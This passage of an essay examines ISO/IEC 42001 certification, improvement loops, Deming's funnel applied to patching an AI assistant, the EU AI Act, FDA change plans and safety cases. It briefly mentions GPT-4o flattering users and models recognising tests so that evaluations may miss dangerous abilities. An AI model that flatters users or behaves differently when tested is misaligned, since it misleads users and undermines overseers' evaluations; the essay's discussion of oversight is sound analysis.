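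The standard therefore sets no control limit or specification limit. Our company could meet the monitoring requirement with a daily CUSUM chart, or possibly with a quarterly customer survey if it could defend that choice to an auditor. ISO's *Harmonized structure for MSS with guidance for use* (2023), a draft guide for people who write these standards, explains that a duty to "determine" something does not specifically require a written record. The company must keep its monitoring results, but the clause doesn't explicitly require it to record why it chose that measure.

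This vagueness is deliberate. In its rules for new management standards, ISO/IEC (2021) lists product specifications, test methods and performance levels under "Exclusions". A standard that applies to hospitals, banks and model developers could hardly set one failure rate for them all. In *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, however, data protection officer Henry Davies calls the standard "light on detail" and says it won't suit organisations that want a complete template for regulating themselves.

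The shared text requires an organisation to ensure that relevant products and services from outside are controlled, which is difficult for a company that rents its model. The company can write a notice period into its contract and test for unannounced changes, but it can't stop a vendor from replacing the model overnight.

### The three-year certificate

In July 2025 ISO (2025) published a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, for the bodies that certify AI management systems. India's accreditation board for such bodies reproduces its clauses, along with the general rules for certification audits, in NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026). The cycle is:

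| Time | Audit |
|---|---|
| Before certification | A two-stage audit of the whole management system |
| Within 12 months of certification | First surveillance audit |
| Second year | Second surveillance audit |
| Third year, before the certificate expires | Recertification audit of the whole system |

The second stage of the initial audit usually lasts one to three weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework*. Surveillance audits focus on operation, evaluation and improvement, plus a sample of the annex's controls. They take about a third as long as the initial audit, according to the Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*.

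At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that the best models can complete grows tenfold between yearly audits. Over the three years of a certificate, it would grow about a thousandfold if the trend lasted that long. The comparison is a little unfair because nobody designed these audits to track models, but it does show that organizations can't rely on scheduled audits to notice a new ability.

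Certifiers can act between scheduled audits. The client must report major changes to its management system and processes without delay, and NABCB lists complaints and changes among the reasons for a short-notice or unannounced audit. But a new model isn't necessarily a reportable change. If our company replaced its assistant with a far stronger one a week after an audit but kept the same committees and procedures, it could reasonably conclude that its management system hadn't changed.

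The auditors also see only part of the organisation, because they work from samples and a client may ask to withhold confidential material such as source code or raw data. If the certifier decides that it can't audit adequately without that material, the audit has to wait until the client provides access. Before granting a certificate, the certifier must verify that the client has corrected any major failure to meet the standard, but it can accept a plan for correcting a minor one. Serious or persistent failure leads to suspension, rarely for more than six months. A client that hasn't fixed the problem by then loses some or all of its certification. These penalties apply to the certificate, so the client can keep running the AI system.

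### Four assumptions behind the loop

An improvement loop assumes that failures are survivable, feedback arrives before the next large change, people can find what caused the failures, and corrections carry over to the next version. These assumptions are more plausible for a deployed classifier, such as the hospital's model for predicting readmissions, than for a new frontier model.

Failures of the readmission model can kill patients, but they affect one patient at a time, and the hospital can return to its doctors' judgment. Most failures of frontier models are also survivable. For example, OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o four days after introducing it. But a new model's first serious failure could be an attack on a power grid or the theft of the model's weights. Harms like these require checking first, and an improvement loop puts "Do" before "Check".

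The hospital knows within 30 days whether each patient came back. If it replaces the model once a year, it has complete results for about eleven months of patients before the next version arrives. A developer that releases a model every four months has much less time. Anthropic took 34 days, more than a quarter of that cycle, to reverse its deliberate March 2026 cut in Claude Code's default reasoning. Feedback on rare misuse may take longer than four months to arrive.

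Causes can often be found for both kinds of system. The hospital can check whether its patients have changed or whether the same patients now have different outcomes. Anthropic eventually traced its 2025 quality problems to three bugs in its servers. Causes are harder to find when the behaviour comes from training. Jerry Kaplan's experiments with retrained models showed that internal readings could reveal a change without showing whether it was harmful. Baherwani and colleagues found what produced sudden abilities in small models, but for tasks as simple as continuing a list of numbers. If a developer can't find the cause, it can still block the symptom, though the same fault may then appear in another form.

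Whether a correction carries over to the next model depends on what the developer corrected. The hospital can retrain next year's model with the same method and repaired data. A frontier developer may change the architecture, data and training method at once, so an instruction that stopped one model from flattering users may have no effect on its successor, or may make it rude. Corrections to the tests last longer. When OpenAI turned the failures of its long-running model into new evaluations in July 2026, it could apply them to every later model, at least until those models learned to recognise the tests.

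### Deming's funnel

Even if all four assumptions hold, a loop can make a system worse by correcting too much. Deming demonstrated this with an experiment that he credited to the statistician Lloyd Nelson. Someone drops a marble through a funnel onto a sheet of paper with a target on it, and marks where the marble comes to rest. It rarely stops exactly on the target, because it bounces and rolls. Olsen (2007), in *Deming's Quality Experiments Revisited*, gives four rules for what to do before the next drop:

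1. Leave the funnel aimed at the target.
2. Move the funnel from its current position by the size of the last error, in the opposite direction.
3. Do the same, but measure the move from the target instead of from the funnel's current position.
4. Put the funnel over the spot where the last marble stopped.

Rule 2 looks like common sense. If the marble stopped 3 cm to the right, move the funnel 3 cm to the left. To see why it fails, let *f*ₜ be the funnel's distance from the target at drop *t* and *e*ₜ the marble's random roll, so that the marble stops at

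*x*ₜ = *f*ₜ + *e*ₜ.

Under rule 2 the next funnel position is *f*ₜ − *x*ₜ, which equals −*e*ₜ. The next marble therefore stops at

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *e*ₜ₊₁ − *e*ₜ.

Each result now contains two random rolls instead of one. If the rolls are independent and each has variance *σ*², the result has variance 2*σ*², twice what it would be if nobody had moved the funnel. Rules 3 and 4 are worse, because rule 3 sends the marble back and forth across the target in ever wider swings and rule 4 lets it drift away without limit. A company's standards can drift in the same way when each cycle starts from the last one's result.

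Deming called such adjustments tampering. Georgantzas and Orsini, in *Tampering Dynamics*, define it as reacting to common-cause variation as if it had a special cause. In one of their examples, each person who enters a conference room feels too hot or too cold and resets the thermostat. The temperature varies more over the day than if everyone had left it alone.

The company could do the same thing with its assistant. Say it wants the assistant to refuse 10 per cent of a set of borderline requests, and tests this with 400 of them every day. Even if the true refusal rate is 10 per cent, the daily results will have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. On Monday the assistant happens to refuse 12 per cent, so an engineer loosens its instructions enough to lower the rate by 2 points. The true rate is now 8 per cent, and on Tuesday the engineer probably tightens the instructions again.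 With daily adjustments like these, the standard deviation of the results rises to 2.1 points. Customers are also worse off, because the true rate now changes every day instead of staying steady.

This result depends on the process being stable. Georgantzas and Orsini note that MacGregor used the same experiment in 1990 to show the value of adjusting a process whose average drifts. Suppose the true level takes a small random step after every reading, with a variance one twentieth of the chance variance in a single reading. The variance of the results, in multiples of that chance variance, is then:

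| Share of each error corrected | Stable process | Drifting process |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 6.0 after 100 readings, and still growing |
| 20 per cent | 1.1 | 1.25 |
| All of it | 2.0 | 2.05 |

Correcting a fifth of each error does little harm if the process is stable and helps a lot if it drifts. It works poorly after an abrupt jump, because about a tenth of the jump remains after ten readings. Waiting for a control chart's alarm and then removing the cause completely works better for jumps.

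### Patching after every bad answer

A patch after a bad answer usually isn't an adjustment of a measured size, so the funnel's arithmetic doesn't apply exactly. A patch can also be a lasting improvement, which moving the funnel never is, but it can have harmful side effects. Suppose the assistant fails eight of the 400 test prompts and the company adds an instruction for each failure. Each instruction fixes its own prompt but gives every passing prompt a 0.3 per cent chance of starting to fail, which causes about 1.2 new failures on average. After eight patches the assistant fails more than nine prompts on average, even though the company has fixed the original eight. The company would have to rerun all 400 prompts to see the rise, which is small enough to look like chance.

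If failures come from common causes, improvement "requires fundamental change in the process", according to the University of Alberta's *The Funnel Experiment*. The company would do better to collect a month of failures (about 240 at eight a day), sort them by type, and retrain the assistant on the most common type. It could then compare the old and new versions on prompts it hadn't used for training.

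Some single failures justify immediate action. If the assistant sends one customer another customer's medical records, the company should block that route the same day, whether or not the failure rate has changed. Shewhart's distinction between causes helps people decide where to look for an explanation, but how urgently they should act depends on the harm.

ISO/IEC 42001 allows this judgment. It defines a nonconformity as a failure to meet a requirement, so what counts as one depends largely on how the company words its own requirements. Eight unsafe answers in a day are eight nonconformities if the company promises none, but they aren't a nonconformity if it promises a failure rate below 3 per cent. In either case, the shared text requires the company to evaluate whether it needs to remove the cause, and to keep its response in proportion to the effects. It doesn't require a patch for every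 failure, although a manager might order one anyway to close the case before the next audit.

### What the standard does well

According to the website ISO 42001 Consultant, the standard requires organisations to repeat their AI risk assessment at planned intervals and also when significant changes occur, including changes to the AI system and its deployment. Critics who object to the fixed intervals overlook this second trigger. Under it, the company that replaced its assistant a week after the audit would have to reassess the risks itself, even if it didn't have to tell its certifier. A companion guide on impact assessments similarly recommends them at design, at deployment and after significant changes, according to the law firm CMS's *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*. Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* (2025) also describes logs, monitoring and retraining triggers as ways to deal with drifting data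 and systems that keep learning.

The certificate concerns the organisation, so it would also be wrong to blame it for failing to guarantee a model's safety. NABCB's text requires certificates to state that they don't authorise product labelling, and forbids companies to put the certification mark on a product. The organisation is more stable than its models. Our company might use six models in three years but keep the same safety officer, procedure for reporting problems and archive of test results.

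An organisation that follows the standard has decided who is responsible for what and keeps records of its risks, tests and earlier failures, all of which are useful when something unexpected happens. A register of changes might have shortened Anthropic's search for its server faults in 2025. The standard could encourage such a register, but somebody would still have to decide to include server changes in it.

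Neither Davies nor Standards Australia offers data on whether certified organisations have fewer or less serious failures. Simply comparing incident rates would be misleading, because careful companies are probably more likely to seek certification. A convincing study would follow similar organisations with and without certificates for several years, but the rules for certifiers are less than two years old. Without such evidence, a certificate is a sign of how a company organises its work and only weak evidence that its AI is safe.

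### The EU AI Act

A gate is a condition that a system must meet before anyone may release or change it. ISO/IEC 42001 includes a gate by requiring managers to accept the remaining risk, but the organisation chooses how strict to make it. The EU's AI Act sets some conditions by law for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. The provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market, although providers assess this themselves for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists.

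The Act builds a loop around this gate, much like ISO's. Article 17 requires a quality management system with written procedures for testing, managing changes and reporting incidents. Article 72 requires a plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life. The Act is stricter than the standard about how providers must respond to problems. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. In most cases, it must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died.

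The Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. It makes an exception for systems that keep learning after release, if the provider described the changes in advance and the first assessment covered them. For other changes, the requirement depends on what counts as substantial, and a provider that rents its underlying model may not know that the model has changed.

Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, duties were to begin on 2 August 2026 for high-risk uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively, so the duties may begin later than first planned. An ISO certificate doesn't prove that a company meets these duties. According to NABCB's text, a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit".

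### Pre-approved changes to medical devices

Since December 2022, American law has allowed medical device manufacturers to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol and each new version passes the protocol's tests.

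The maker of the hospital's readmission model might get approval to retrain it every six months on data from new hospitals. The plan could require each version to catch at least 80 per cent of readmissions, on a test set that the maker never uses for training, before it is released. Because the threshold stays fixed, small declines from one version to the next can't add up to a released model that scores below it.

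These plans are relevant to abrupt change because they cover only foreseen changes. If retraining unexpectedly allowed the model to recommend drug doses, the maker would need to go back to the FDA before offering that use. This works because a medical device has a stated purpose. A frontier model has thousands of uses that its developer never listed, so a similar plan would either stop almost every release or describe the changes so broadly that it no longer restricted anything. The approach suits narrower products built on such a model much better.

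### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil and gas platforms after the 1988 Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people. The regulator must accept the operator's safety case before a platform can operate. OpenAI's September 2026 proposal for frontier training runs follows the same principle. An improvement loop, by contrast, lets work continue until someone finds a problem.

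Suppose the company wants to let its assistant send emails. It might claim that the assistant won't leak customer data, and support this with three narrower claims: the assistant can't open the customer database, a filter stops messages that contain account numbers, and staff can shut off the email tool within five minutes. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as a review of access rights, a test of the filter on thousands of messages, and a timed drill. A reviewer can then challenge the weakest part of the argument, perhaps by asking what happens when a customer pastes someone else's data into the conversation.

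The more claims a safety case depends on, the more likely it is that at least one is false. If it depends on ten independent claims and each is 95 per cent likely to be true, there is only about a 60 per cent chance that all ten are. One false claim doesn't necessarily make the system dangerous, but the case no longer shows that the system is safe. For a frontier model, the hardest claim to support is often that it lacks some dangerous ability, because tests may miss the ability or the model may recognise that it is being tested.

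People can also write a safety case to justify a conclusion they have already reached. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found serious errors in the Nimrod's safety case, and blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for thirty years. An independent reviewer who can reject the safety case is therefore as important as the safety case itself.

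Control charts can help keep a safety case valid after release. If the case for the email tool assumes that the filter misses no more than one dangerous message in a thousand, the company can chart the misses in a random sample and suspend the tool when the chart signals. Under the safety case, a signal leads to suspension because the company has permission to run the tool only while the assumption holds.
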